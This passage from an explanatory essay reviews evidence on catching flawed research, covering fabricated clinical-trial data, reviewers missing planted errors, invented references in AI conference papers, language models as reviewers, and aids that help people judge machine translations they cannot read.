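Carlisle may also have become stricter or more skilled over time. But his detection rate without patient data was still only about 3% after the change, and his rate with patient data was no higher than before. In his statistical model, the period made no significant difference once he accounted for whether he had the spreadsheet. The 29% still depends on his personal threshold for calling data false, but a shift in that threshold seems unlikely to have produced most of the increase.

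### Why screening the averages was not enough

Analyzing spreadsheets takes a long time, so a journal might prefer to run a statistical check on each manuscript and request data only from the trials that fail. Carlisle had helped develop such a check, which Klang and Olsson (2026) explain in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*. Because chance alone determines who is in each group, the groups should differ at the start of the trial by about as much as chance would produce. A statistical test on each variable gives a p value, the probability that chance would produce a difference at least as large as the reported one. Across many properly randomized trials, these p values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

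A procedure called Stouffer's method combines the $k$ p values from one trial:

$$Z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Phi^{-1}(p_i)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Suppose two groups are very alike on five independent variables, with a p value of 0.9 on each. One such p value would be unremarkable, but five give a $Z$ of 5 × 1.28 / √5, or 2.87, because $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28. Chance would produce a $Z$ that high in only about one in 500 trials.

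In his lecture, Carlisle recalls reviewing 68 trials by the Japanese anesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii, in which side effects were often too uniform, with headaches in exactly 3 of 40 patients in each of three groups. Carlisle later analyzed the baseline averages in Fujii's papers, and after an investigation, journals retracted 172 of them. The same kind of analysis led to the retraction of PREDIMED, a large trial of the Mediterranean diet, although Carlisle does not attribute its errors to deceit. The case against Fujii depended on evidence from many papers, but an editor often has only one.

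The *New England Journal of Medicine* had used a combined p value below 0.01 to trigger investigations. In the *Anaesthesia* sample, a journal that requested spreadsheets only below that threshold would have missed 61 of the 73 trials in which Carlisle found false data. A low value was still informative, since 12 of the 25 trials below the threshold contained false data. This share may be inflated, however, because low values prompted most of his early requests for spreadsheets.

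The check can also flag honest trials. Klang and Olsson applied it to 568 published trials from all areas of medicine and found that 26.2% had combined values in the outer tenth of the range, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Authors confusing the standard deviation with the standard error could explain about a fifth of these extreme results. Correlated variables, such as height and weight, can also produce extreme results, because the method treats them as independent evidence. When Klang and Olsson assumed a correlation of 0.8 between every pair of variables in a trial, the share of extreme results fell to 9.2%. They consider correlations that strong unlikely but conclude that the method cannot establish whether any particular trial is unsound.

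### Fabrications missed with the data available

Even with the spreadsheets, Carlisle missed some fabrications at first. In one trial, sequences of numbers repeated within the columns for one treatment group, and he did not notice until the paper's fourth revision. The authors explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the data.

Carlisle had edited another trial through five revisions without seeing its data, and the journal published it in March 2019. That month the journal asked for the spreadsheet, which had 536 rows and 91 columns. Carlisle did not notice that segments had been copied until he sorted the patients by age, height and weight, which placed copied patients next to the originals. He spent more than 24 hours on the file. In a third case, three trials by the same authors shared some participants, with details such as age or weight altered. He discovered this only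 when he looked at the three spreadsheets together while writing his study.

An editor who has the data still needs the time and skill to check it. Carlisle told Ioannidis that he spent about three hours on each trial with a spreadsheet. At that rate, the 137 spreadsheets from the year after the policy change would have taken about 410 hours, or ten working weeks, and Ioannidis expects less experienced editors to be slower.

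Ioannidis also warns against trusting a trial because its spreadsheet looks clean. Authors share a final version, which they may have edited dozens of times and which does not show how they allocated, treated or measured the patients. An editor who feels reassured merely because the authors sent a spreadsheet is more confident but no better at judging the trial. How often this happens is unknown, because Carlisle recorded his decisions about the trials but not how confident he or other editors were.

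### Warning signs in the manuscript

Editors would need fewer spreadsheets of patient data if they could recognize untrustworthy trials by other features. Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, looked for such features in 209 of the 212 trials from the period after the policy change. They used the results of the original investigations to class 35 trials as problematic, their term for Carlisle's zombies, and 27 as questionable, meaning they had substantial faults that would not have justified retraction. Patient data were available for all 35 problematic trials.

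The manuscripts contained few useful clues. Problematic trials had fewer authors (a median of five, against seven for the rest), and their authors submitted manuscripts sooner after recruiting the last patient (149 days against 309), though many manuscripts did not give enough dates to calculate the delay. Almost equal shares of both groups were on a public trial registry, and their p values for the main result did not clearly differ. Every problematic trial took place at a single center, but so did 168 of the other 174, so knowing that a trial had only one center raises the probability that it is problematic only from 16.7% to 17.2%.

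Promises to share data were not a sign of honesty either. Ten of the 35 problematic manuscripts (29%) said the data were available openly or on request, compared with 24 of the other 174 (14%). Actually sharing the data may be a better sign. AusDoc's *Why don’t studies publish the raw data for experts to scrutinise?* reports on a Monash University study of 265 trials on inducing labor, in which trials that shared patient data were more likely to meet criteria for trustworthiness, such as registration in advance.

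Bramley and colleagues also tried a standard tool for rating a trial's *risk of bias*, the risk that weaknesses in its design, conduct or reporting have distorted the result. The assessor did not know which trials were problematic and which were only questionable. The assessor rated 34% of the problematic trials as high risk, compared with 44% of the questionable ones, and the only two trials rated as low risk were problematic. Someone who invents patients can also describe a sound method for randomizing them, and an assessor working from the manuscript takes that description at face value. Bramley and colleagues did not rate the trials that had raised no concerns, so we don't know from their study whether the tool can distinguish problematic trials from sound ones.

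The study reuses Carlisle's labels, and he found nearly all the zombies by studying patient data, so the finding that every problematic trial had such data is partly circular. Bramley and colleagues would have counted any fabricated trials among the 71 without patient data as not problematic, making the two groups look more alike than they are. With only 35 problematic trials, the study could also have missed moderate differences. It is good evidence that no single feature of a manuscript reveals fabrication, but weaker evidence that a combination of features could never help.

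### Getting authors to supply the data

Authors usually send their data when a journal asks before deciding whether to publish. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) followed the 68 trials that *Anaesthesia* sent for peer review between June 2023 and February 2024. Authors supplied patient data for 59 of them (87%), although 53 of the manuscripts had no statement about data availability. One group withdrew its paper after the request. Bramley checked whether the files could in principle reproduce the results but did not run the analyses, so the 87% measures how often authors cooperated and does not show whether they were honest.

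The request also led authors to report errors they had found in their own manuscripts for six trials (9%), before anyone at the journal had pointed to a problem. Bramley suggests that authors check their work when they expect scrutiny. If so, asking for data improves some manuscripts even when no editor has time to analyze it. It would do little to stop a determined fabricator, who could send an invented spreadsheet.

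*Position statement from the Editors of Anaesthesia and Anaesthesia Reports* (Wiles, Klein and Shelton, 2023) requires authors to supply patient data for every randomized trial that *Anaesthesia* provisionally accepts. The journal screens the data with Carlisle's methods and deletes them after final acceptance, so readers cannot repeat the check.

*The BMJ* chose public access instead. Since 2013 it had required researchers to share data from drug and device trials on reasonable request, and in 2015 it extended this rule to all trials. Loder, Macdonald and colleagues (2024) admit in *Mandatory data and code sharing for research published by The BMJ* that not all authors kept their promise to share. For trials submitted from May 2024, authors must post the data in a public repository before publication. *Availability of individual patient data* reports that none of the 32 trials the journal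 published in 2023 had openly available patient data, compared with 19 of 33 (58%) in 2025. Another seven articles linked to a repository where the researchers found no data. At five other medical journals with looser rules, the share of trials with open data ranged from 0% to 5.6%.

Those journals are closer to the norm. *Medical Journal Policies on Requirements for Clinical Trial Registration*, by Hwang, Song and colleagues, reviewed the policies of 380 journals that publish trials and found that 27% required authors to make patient-level data public, 57% recommended it and 15% did not mention it. Even the 27% is generous, because the study counted the word "should" as a requirement. Many journals only ask authors to state whether they intend to share data. BCMJ's *Data Sharing and Reproducibility*, for example, requires authors to say whether they will share patient data and does not accept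 "undecided" as an answer.

Rejecting a zombie trial does not necessarily keep it out of the medical literature. Carlisle found that 24 of the trials with false data were later published, including 15 that he had judged fatally flawed. Only three of the 24 appeared in *Anaesthesia*. Confidentiality rules had prevented the journal from warning other editors. In his lecture, Carlisle predicts that spreadsheets will become less revealing as AI makes it easier to generate patient data that pass the best checks. He proposes that research institutions record each measurement in a tamper-resistant log as soon as someone takes it.

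## Errors and invented references that reviewers could have caught

Carlisle needed spreadsheets to find most of the false data in the trials he examined, because the manuscripts showed no sign of it. But peer reviewers, the outside experts who advise a journal or conference on what to publish, also miss errors that are visible in the manuscript itself. They also miss references to papers that don't exist, which a web search would expose. In these cases the reviewer has the source or could get it in a few minutes, so lack of access can't explain why the errors were missed.

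### Errors planted in medical manuscripts

To measure what share of errors reviewers catch, researchers must know how many there are, so they plant the errors themselves. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment with 607 reviewers for *The BMJ*. The researchers took three published reports of randomized trials, all about ways of organizing clinical work, disguised their origins, and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. Reviewers received the papers months apart and knew they were taking part in a study.

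On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They did worse on the minor errors, finding about one in five, according to *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022). The error they caught most often was biased randomization, in which something other than chance influences which patients get which treatment. This is a well-known error, so reviewers probably knew to look for it. They were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context.

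Richard Smith, a former editor of *The BMJ*, has described an earlier test in which he sent a paper with eight planted errors to 300 reviewers. None spotted more than five. One of the 300 objected in a letter to *Times Higher Education*. This reviewer had listed three fatal flaws, told the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look for more flaws if asked. The editor had everything needed for a decision from that review, even though it would score only three out of eight.

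Some of the 607 reviewers may also have stopped looking for errors once they had found enough to recommend rejection. That can't fully explain the errors they missed, because the reviewers who did not recommend rejection found even fewer. Fewer than 40% of them noticed the biased randomization in any of the three papers, compared with more than 60% of those who recommended rejection.

In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, an earlier report on the same experiment, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) considered rejection the right recommendation for all three papers. About a quarter of the untrained reviewers recommended something else for the second and third papers. Not all of these recommendations were strictly false positives, since a reviewer could ask for major revisions, but these reviewers did think the papers could be saved.

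A few reviewers searched for related work and found an already published version of the paper they were reading. Some assumed that the paper must therefore be good. Others asked why a published version existed, realized that someone had tampered with the copy they were reviewing, and looked harder.

The result of a trial can also affect how closely reviewers look at its methods. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarizes an experiment by Emerson and colleagues, who sent each of 210 reviewers one of two versions of a trial report. The versions differed only in whether the treatment had worked. Reviewers found more errors in the version with no difference between treatments, gave its methods lower scores and were less likely to recommend publishing it.

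### Contradictions in a published trial

Planted errors might be unusually hard to spot, or reviewers might not try hard on a paper they know to be a test. *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues, 2015) instead used a real published study of stem-cell treatment in 391 patients with heart failure. The study had passed peer review, and the journal had re-examined and cleared it after critics complained. It still contained at least 39 contradictions, pairs of statements that could not both be true. For example, it reported a characteristic in 18.1% of a group of 200 patients, which would be 36.2 people. It gave a change from 1,546 to 1,539 as −29.3. It also reported follow-up examinations of patients who had died or dropped out.

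Cole and colleagues asked 260 people to examine the tables and figures for such contradictions. These readers missed 95.3% of the contradictions, and 62% found none. Half of the readers were medical students, but the median number found by everyone else was also zero. Even the most noticeable contradiction was missed by 82% of readers. Nobody noticed that the figures implied a patient with a score of −24.8 on a scale of heart-failure severity that starts at 1.

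These readers were a convenience sample, and those who recorded their time typically spent only 20 minutes. Many also didn't do what Cole and colleagues had asked. Only 30% said afterwards that they had searched both main tables for contradictions. Others had compared the treatment groups or thought about the conclusions, as people normally do when they read a paper and take its numbers as given.

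More readers would help, up to a point. If each reader had an independent 4.7% chance of noticing a given contradiction, 15 readers would have a slightly better than even chance of catching it. But some contradictions were much easier to notice than others, so extra readers mostly find the easy ones again, and 260 readers were too few to catch the hardest.

Cole and colleagues also describe how contradictions in a paper can go unchecked because journal editors hope readers will look for them, while readers assume the editors already have.

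### Training, checklists and statistical reviewers

Schroter and colleagues tested whether training would help. After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a full-day workshop and another received a self-teaching package. On the second paper, two to three months later, the self-taught reviewers found 3.14 major errors on average and the workshop group 2.96, while untrained reviewers found 2.13. By the third paper, about six months after that, the gap had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for each reviewer's starting score and for multiple comparisons.

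Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a systematic review from an organization that assesses medical evidence, is slightly more favorable to training. It reports that reviewers found an average of 3.25 errors with training and 2.7 without. These figures apparently come from the same third paper, with both trained groups combined. Either way, trained reviewers missed almost two-thirds of the major errors.

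Of the reviewers who gave an opinion, 81% of the workshop group and 82% of the self-taught group thought that their reviews would improve, but the two editors who rated every review did not see such a benefit. The self-taught group's reviews of the second paper scored 0.29 points higher than the control group's on a five-point scale, less than the 0.4 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest difference worth having. There was no significant difference on the third paper.

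Training made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. For the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group and 84% of the workshop group did so, against 76% of the untrained group. For the third, the figures were 91% for the self-taught group and 74% for the untrained group. All three papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer who rejected them all without reading them would have made the right recommendation every time. Because the study included no sound paper, we can't tell how far training helped reviewers distinguish sound papers from flawed ones and how far it only made them harsher.

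Another approach is to give part of the review to a specialist. In *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007) randomly assigned manuscripts at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica* to four kinds of review. Every manuscript went to two clinical reviewers. Some also went to a statistical reviewer, some came with a suggestion that the clinical reviewers use a reporting checklist, and some had both. Two assessors who did not know which kind of review each manuscript had received scored the quality of 115 manuscripts before and after review, on a scale from 36 to 180.

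Manuscripts reviewed without a statistician improved by about 4.6 points. Adding a statistician raised the improvement by another 5.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7), roughly doubling the effect of peer review. Suggesting a checklist added 0.9 points (−0.3 to 2.1), which was not statistically significant.

The manuscripts with a statistician also had one more reviewer than the others, so a third clinician might have produced some of the same gain. But the largest improvements were in the description of the statistical methods and the clarity of the reported results, where one would expect a statistician to make a difference. A more serious limitation is that the scale measures how well authors reported their work. A manuscript can gain points by describing a bad analysis clearly, and nobody counted the errors the reviewers caught.

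Later evidence supports the checklist result despite a weakness in the study's design. Cobo and colleagues never asked whether the reviewers had opened the checklist, so they tested only the effect of suggesting it. Cochrane later combined two trials, with 421 manuscripts, in which journals emailed reviewers a reminder to check particular items. The reminders, which gave reviewers no extra time or skill, probably had little or no effect on how completely authors reported their work.

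Journals could also recruit more reviewers of the same kind. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 45 studies in which two reviewers' ratings of the same manuscript correlated at only 0.34. By the standard formula, the average of five such ratings would correlate at about 0.72 with the average of another five. The verdict would be more consistent, but if all five reviewers left the arithmetic to someone else, they would agree on a paper without having checked it.

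### References to papers that do not exist

Checking a reference takes even less expertise than checking a percentage. Yet in 2025, references to nonexistent papers got into the proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and identified 100 invented references in 53 of them. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorts GPTZero's list by type and notes that three to five experts had reviewed each paper.

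| Main fault in the reference | Number | What a reader who checks it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely invented | 66 | No such paper |
| Real and false details mixed | 27 | A real paper or group of authors that does not match the rest of the reference |
| Working link with false details | 4 | An unrelated paper |
| Unfilled template | 2 | Placeholder text in the reference itself |
| Plausible title that no paper has | 1 | Similar work, perhaps by the same author |

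GPTZero has a commercial reason to find many invented references and to publicize them. Its staff confirmed each one that the software flagged, but its web page gives the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and 53 in another. Anybody can look up the 100 references without trusting the company, but it is harder to check how many the software missed.

In *HalluCitation Matters*, university researchers Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) used their own software to examine all 17,842 papers from three major computational-linguistics conferences and their workshops in 2024 and 2025. They found at least one invented reference in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 (0.28% of that year's papers) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). They regard these figures as a minimum because the software examined only references that mentioned certain conferences or a preprint server.

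An invented reference shows that a paper's authors cited something they had not read, but it does not prove that their results are wrong or that a language model wrote any of the paper. Sakai and colleagues found a nonexistent paper listed in Google Scholar, and an author could have copied that entry in good faith. Ansari traced one of the NeurIPS references to an earlier preprint that contained the same invented reference.

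### Why reviewers did not open them

Most of the invented references look right to a reader who doesn't look them up. Their titles use the field's vocabulary, their journals or conferences are real or sound real, and their volume and page numbers have the usual form. One reference names nine power-system engineers who did publish together in 2020, but its title, volume and page numbers are wrong. A reviewer who knows the engineers' work might find the reference more convincing than a reviewer who doesn't.

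Even a reviewer who clicks may be satisfied too soon. Besides the four references whose main fault was a working link to an unrelated paper, Ansari found this as a secondary fault in another 29. The link opens a genuine paper, and only a comparison of titles and authors reveals the mismatch. (Ansari makes much of the fact that all 100 references had more than one kind of fault. But the coding scheme assigned every reference a primary and a secondary fault, so this result was guaranteed.)

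Some published references had obvious placeholder names for authors, so fluency and plausibility can't fully explain why invented references get published. One listed its author as "Firstname Lastname", and another credited a paper to "John Smith and Jane Doe". Ansari infers that reviewers don't normally check references, but did not see the reviews or question the reviewers, and authors could have added some of the references after acceptance. However, GPTZero also found more than 50 invented references in papers still under review for ICLR, another AI conference, and reviewers had given some of those papers an average score of 8 out of 10.

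Reviewers may reasonably skip checking references because a spot check rarely finds an invented one. The median paper in Sakai and colleagues' sample had 39 references. If a reviewer opens five random references in a paper with 40, one of which is invented, the chance of picking the invented one is one in eight. If 2.59% of papers have an invented reference, the reviewer can expect to check about 300 papers, and open 1,500 references, before finding the first. Reviewers already work under strict deadlines, and Sakai and colleagues note that a late review can lead to the rejection of the reviewer's own submission. Trusting the list is sensible for a single overworked reviewer, but if every reviewer does the same, invented references go unchecked.

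### Automatic reference checks

Software can check every reference because each check takes little computation. Sakai and colleagues' program extracted 741,656 references from the papers and searched databases for titles matching those within its scope. It flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers, and the researchers examined the flagged papers by hand. They counted a reference as invented if they could find no such paper, or if the closest match differed in at least two important details, such as title and authors.

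Only one flagged paper in ten contained an invented reference. Most of the rest were false alarms, caused for instance by errors in reading the PDF. Rejecting every flagged paper would have wrongly excluded 2,655 papers. Of the 77 papers with four or more flags, 59 had an invented reference, but investigating only those 77 would have missed 236 of the 295 affected papers.

The program therefore helps a person decide where to look. Ansari recommends running such checks at or before submission, as do Sakai and colleagues, which would let authors correct honest mistakes and leave reviewers free to judge the research. The check also needs a reliable database, because software that accepts a Google Scholar entry as proof that a paper exists would pass the nonexistent paper that Sakai and colleagues found there. No check of this kind can show whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites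 it.

The same division of labor would suit the contradictions in Cole and colleagues' trial. A program can calculate that 18.1% of 200 is not a whole number of patients, and it can apply the same check to every table. Somebody with medical or statistical training must still decide whether the discrepancy is a misprint, a missing patient or a reason to distrust the trial.

### AI models as reviewers

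Language models can check for errors that no simple rule can detect. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 detected about 53% of deliberately inserted errors. The *BMJ* reviewers found roughly one-third, but they read different papers and looked for different errors, so the figures don't show that the model was better. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, so its score is weak evidence of what the far stronger models of late 2026 can do.

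Tsybulnik and colleagues describe a tenfold arithmetic error in a published study of flame retardants. Human reviewers missed it, but an AI model found it within seconds. The case inspired the Black Spatula Project, whose volunteers use language models to search scientific papers for errors. One success is not enough to estimate how many other errors the model would miss, or how many correct calculations it would question.

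Tsybulnik and colleagues had three models score the same 20 published trial reports against CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting randomized trials. The average score was 80.8% from ChatGPT-4o, 64.4% from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 54.7% from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five of the 20 reports met at least 90% of the checklist according to ChatGPT-4o, but none did according to the other two models.

Such a score is a *verdict*, meaning help that states a conclusion about the output. An editor who saw only one model's score could not tell that another model would have given a very different one. Nobody scored the 20 reports by hand, so we don't know which model was closest to the truth. Part of the disagreement may come from the scoring rules, which counted an item as failed when it did not apply to a trial. The models differed most on whether the report explained why the trial ended or stopped, and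 they may have disagreed about when that item applied.

Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In another study that Tsybulnik and colleagues cite, four models reviewed 22 manuscripts submitted to a surgical journal and gave very similar answers when asked again. But they recommended rejecting between 0% and 9.1% of the manuscripts, while human reviewers rejected 68.2%. An editor who repeated the question to check the answer would have become more confident in a recommendation that was probably too lenient.

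A model is more useful when it provides evidence the editor can check. If it flags a percentage in the second table as impossible for a group of 200, the editor can confirm the error by doing the division, without having to trust the model.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can make an entire argument checkable in this way by writing the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which every step must follow by fixed rules from definitions, stated assumptions or earlier results. A small program called the kernel checks each step. The result doesn't depend on whether a famous mathematician, a student or an AI model wrote the proof, or on how persuasive the accompanying paper is.

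This check catches any invented reference, because the program stops with an error if a proof relies on a theorem that is not in the library or elsewhere in the code. Authors can mark a step as unproved and continue, but a reader can use the program to list every assumption behind the final result.

The reader still has to check that the formal theorem matches the paper's description of it. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 when both are natural numbers, so a formula with a minus sign may not mean what it appears to mean. A theorem's assumptions can also contradict one another, in which case the program will accept a proof of any conclusion. Finding such faults takes skill, but the reader can look for them in the statement and its definitions, which are often much shorter than the proof.

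## Translations judged by people who cannot read both languages

When a doctor writes a leaflet and sends out a machine translation of it, the doctor understands only the original and the reader understands only the translation. Neither can compare the two texts, whereas a peer reviewer can look up a suspicious reference. Their position is similar to that of a mathematician who can't read Lean and has to trust someone else's account of what a formal theorem states.

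Translation researchers distinguish a translation's *fluency*, how natural and well formed it is in its own language, from its *adequacy*, how much of the original's meaning it preserves. A reader who knows only the language of the translation can judge its fluency but can only guess at its adequacy, while a sender who knows only the original language can judge neither without help.

### Readers who cannot check the original

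Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, tested how clumsy wording and wrong meaning in a translation affect readers' trust. They showed 89 American adults five machine translations of foreign news and asked after each one how much they trusted the system. The first three and the last were good. The fourth was good for one group, clumsy for another, and fluent but wrong for the third. After rating each translation, participants saw a human translation of the same passage and could change their ratings.

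Average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the clumsy translation, then recovered after the next good one. After the fluent but wrong translation, trust fell by only 0.21, not significantly different from the change in the control group. Everyone counted in this third group had shown, by answering a question, that they understood the false meaning. Their average trust in the wrong translation was 3.00 before they read a human translation that contradicted it and 3.11 afterward.

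Martindale and Carpuat call this a pilot study, and it used only one example of each error. The clumsy example also wasn't very accurate. Half of the participants who had understood all the other translations misunderstood it, so participants had good reason to trust it less. Nobody checked whether they had understood the human translation, and some may never have noticed the contradiction.

In a larger follow-up, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, asked 452 visitors to a language museum to help a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps. Visitors saw a message in Spanish with an English translation and chose which of two pictures matched it. One message said she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, but the translation had "Write" instead of "stepped on", which pointed visitors to a wall of sticky notes rather than a floor covered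 in lettering.

Visitors with good Spanish noticed every kind of error. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not changes of meaning. The 63 visitors with no Spanish did not rate any of the faulty translations significantly lower than the correct ones, even though other English speakers had spotted the clumsy ones without help when Xiao and colleagues tested the materials. Fluency may therefore be a less dependable cue than the earlier study suggested, although a group of 63 could be too small to detect a moderate difference.

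Visitors who knew less Spanish were less confident in their choices, so they had some sense of their limits. But confidence did not vary detectably with the type of error, and visitors who were misled were about as sure as the others. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who don't know Spanish rely on bad translations mainly because they don't know what else to do. The task may have exaggerated this, since visitors had to choose a picture and could not ask for a better translation.

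In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026), 45 participants heard passages in French, read a machine translation, and could spend points to have a professional retranslate individual sentences. A language model then answered a question from the resulting text, and participants earned points if the answer was correct. Over 16 passages, people with intermediate or fluent French got better at choosing the sentences that mattered. People with basic French did not, and tended to order more retranslations to be safe. Participants responded most to English that was incomplete or unnatural.

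Some participants also saw a transcript of the French, and others saw the English with suspicious parts highlighted. The highlights raised accuracy but encouraged over-reliance, while the transcripts did more to help people learn where the system fails. These comparisons are tentative because there were only four to seven people for each combination of aid and language level. The highlights were also unrealistically good, because the software that produced them had a correct English version of the passage.

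Seeing the source text beside a translation may not be enough to judge the translation well. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 people a source text beside either a more faithful translation or a more readable one. For simple stories, people rated the faithful version higher. For literary and philosophical prose, the ratings did not reliably differ. People may have missed what the more readable version left out, or they may have noticed but valued readability as much as faithfulness. A single rating of overall quality can't distinguish these explanations.

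### Four aids for senders

In *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish were asked to imagine passing official COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbor. Each person judged whether 20 translated sentences were safe to share or needed review by a bilingual person, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then judged each sentence again with one of four aids. Five bilingual annotators had decided the correct answers. Half of the translations were safe, and nearly all the unsafe ones contained a planted error that seriously changed the meaning.

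Two of the aids assessed the translation for the sender:

- *Error highlights* marked suspicious words in the Spanish text, with colors for minor, major and critical errors.
- *Explanations* were short assessments of the translation's quality by the language model Llama 3. They did not say whether to share it.

The other two gave the sender something to compare with the original:

- *Back-translation* used Google Translate to turn the Spanish back into English.
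- *Question tables* used a method that the same researchers had introduced in *AskQE* (2025). A model writes questions about the original English sentence, then answers them once from the original and once from the back-translation. If the original mentions mild symptoms and the Spanish says severe, the question "What kind of symptoms do some patients have?" gets two different answers. Matching answers appeared in orange and differing ones in blue.

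The first two are mostly verdicts, while the last two are mostly evidence, although the colors in the question table are also a small verdict. This distinction also matters in fact-checking.

| Aid | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with aid | Decisions changed from right to wrong | Decisions changed from wrong to right | Helpfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 0.593 | 0.647 | 10.0% | 14.4% | 3.83 |
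| Explanation | 0.634 | 0.693 | 13.3% | 19.2% | 4.39 |
| Back-translation | 0.603 | 0.716 | 7.2% | 18.9% | 4.39 |
| Question table | 0.659 | 0.765 | 7.8% | 18.9% | 4.39 |

Every aid except the highlights improved accuracy significantly. The highlights were flawed because they marked words the sender couldn't read, and one participant complained that they didn't show what those words meant.

Explanations helped people correct as many mistakes as back-translations and question tables did, but they raised accuracy less because they also led people to abandon nearly twice as many right answers. Ki and colleagues call every change from right to wrong "over-reliance", whether or not the aid was mistaken. Participants rated explanations exactly as helpful as the two aids that worked better (one wrote, "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish"), so they apparently did not notice how often they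 had abandoned right answers.

Explanations may not be inherently worse. Ki and colleagues did not report how often Llama 3's explanations were right, and a more accurate model might mislead fewer people, although those people would still be unable to check its explanations.

The ranking of the aids is also less certain than it looks. People who used the question table had the highest final accuracy, but they had also been the most accurate before getting help. Their gain of 10.6 percentage points was slightly smaller than the 11.3 points for back-translation. Only about 18 people used each aid, and the significance tests comparing the aids appear to treat each person's 20 decisions as independent. The paper also gives wider confidence intervals, which overlap considerably (0.68 to 0.85 for the question table, 0.63 to 0.76 for explanations). Nobody reconsidered the sentences without an aid,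 so part of every gain may come from taking a second look.

### Good and bad translations

Before getting any aid, participants judged 73.3% of the good translations correctly but only 50.9% of the bad ones. They tended to accept translations, calling about 61% of them safe when only half were. They still accepted good translations more often than bad ones, so they weren't guessing blindly. Numbers and Spanish words that resemble English ones may have helped them tell the difference.

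| Aid | Good translations accepted | Bad translations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 50.9% |
| Error highlights | 75.3% | 54.6% |
| Explanation | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Back-translation | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Question table | 84.8% | 68.7% |

Even with the question table, people accepted almost a third of the bad translations. These false positives are the errors that would harm the neighbor. With explanations, people caught about as many bad translations as with the question table and somewhat more than with back-translation. But explanations scored worse overall because people using them also rejected more good translations. A sender who can easily find a bilingual reviewer might accept those extra rejections.

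### Confidence-weighted accuracy

Ki and colleagues also used a measure that combines accuracy with confidence. They took it from Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*. *Confidence-weighted accuracy*, or CWA, is

$$\text{CWA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\frac{c_i}{5}$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence in decision $i$, from 1 to 5, and $s_i$ is 1 if the decision is right and −1 if it is wrong. A person who is always right and fully confident scores 1, and one who is always wrong and fully confident scores −1. With the aids, the averages were 0.239 for highlights, 0.353 for explanations, 0.388 for back-translation and 0.488 for question tables.

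Ki and colleagues treat a high CWA as a sign of well-calibrated confidence, but the measure can reward overconfidence. Suppose someone is right 60% of the time and can't tell which answers are right. Always stating a confidence of 3 out of 5 gives a score of (0.6 − 0.4) × 3/5 = 0.12, while always stating 5 gives 0.20. The Brier score, where lower is better, would penalize this overconfidence, giving 0.40 for always claiming 100% certainty and 0.24 for always claiming 60%.

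CWA may also rise only because accuracy rises. With back-translation, CWA rose from 0.188 to 0.388. The gain in accuracy alone would have raised it to about 0.39 if people had been equally confident in their right and wrong decisions, and no more confident with the aid than without it. So the higher score is not evidence that back-translation helped people know when they were right.

### Conflicting results on back-translation

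An earlier experiment found that back-translation made senders more confident without making their translations significantly better. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) asked 52 English speakers to write requests for online forms, such as a hotel booking, using software that translated the requests into Czech or Estonian. The participants could reword their English until they were satisfied with the result. They sometimes saw a back-translation, suggested rewordings, highlights on risky words, or a combination of these.

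When back-translation was the only aid, participants' confidence averaged 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.59 across all conditions. Native speakers rated the translations almost the same, averaging 4.24 with back-translation alone and 4.19 across all conditions. Confidence correlated only weakly with translation quality (0.14). Participants were about as confident in a fast Czech system as in a slower one that produced better translations, and Zouhar and colleagues suggest that the speed may have made up for the lower quality.

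This result conflicts with Ki and colleagues' less than it seems to, because the tasks differed. Ki and colleagues asked participants only to decide whether a translation was acceptable, whereas Zouhar and colleagues asked theirs to improve it. A back-translation may show that something is wrong without showing how to fix it. In one case, the Czech for "I teach my son English" came out as teaching him "Englishman", and changing "English" to "English language" in the source fixed the error. In another, someone replaced "has expired" with "is out of date" and got a worse translation.

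The translations were also already good, with an average quality above 4 out of 5, which left little room for improvement. The extra confidence may therefore have been justified overall. The weak correlation is more worrying, because it means people had little idea which of their messages had been translated badly.

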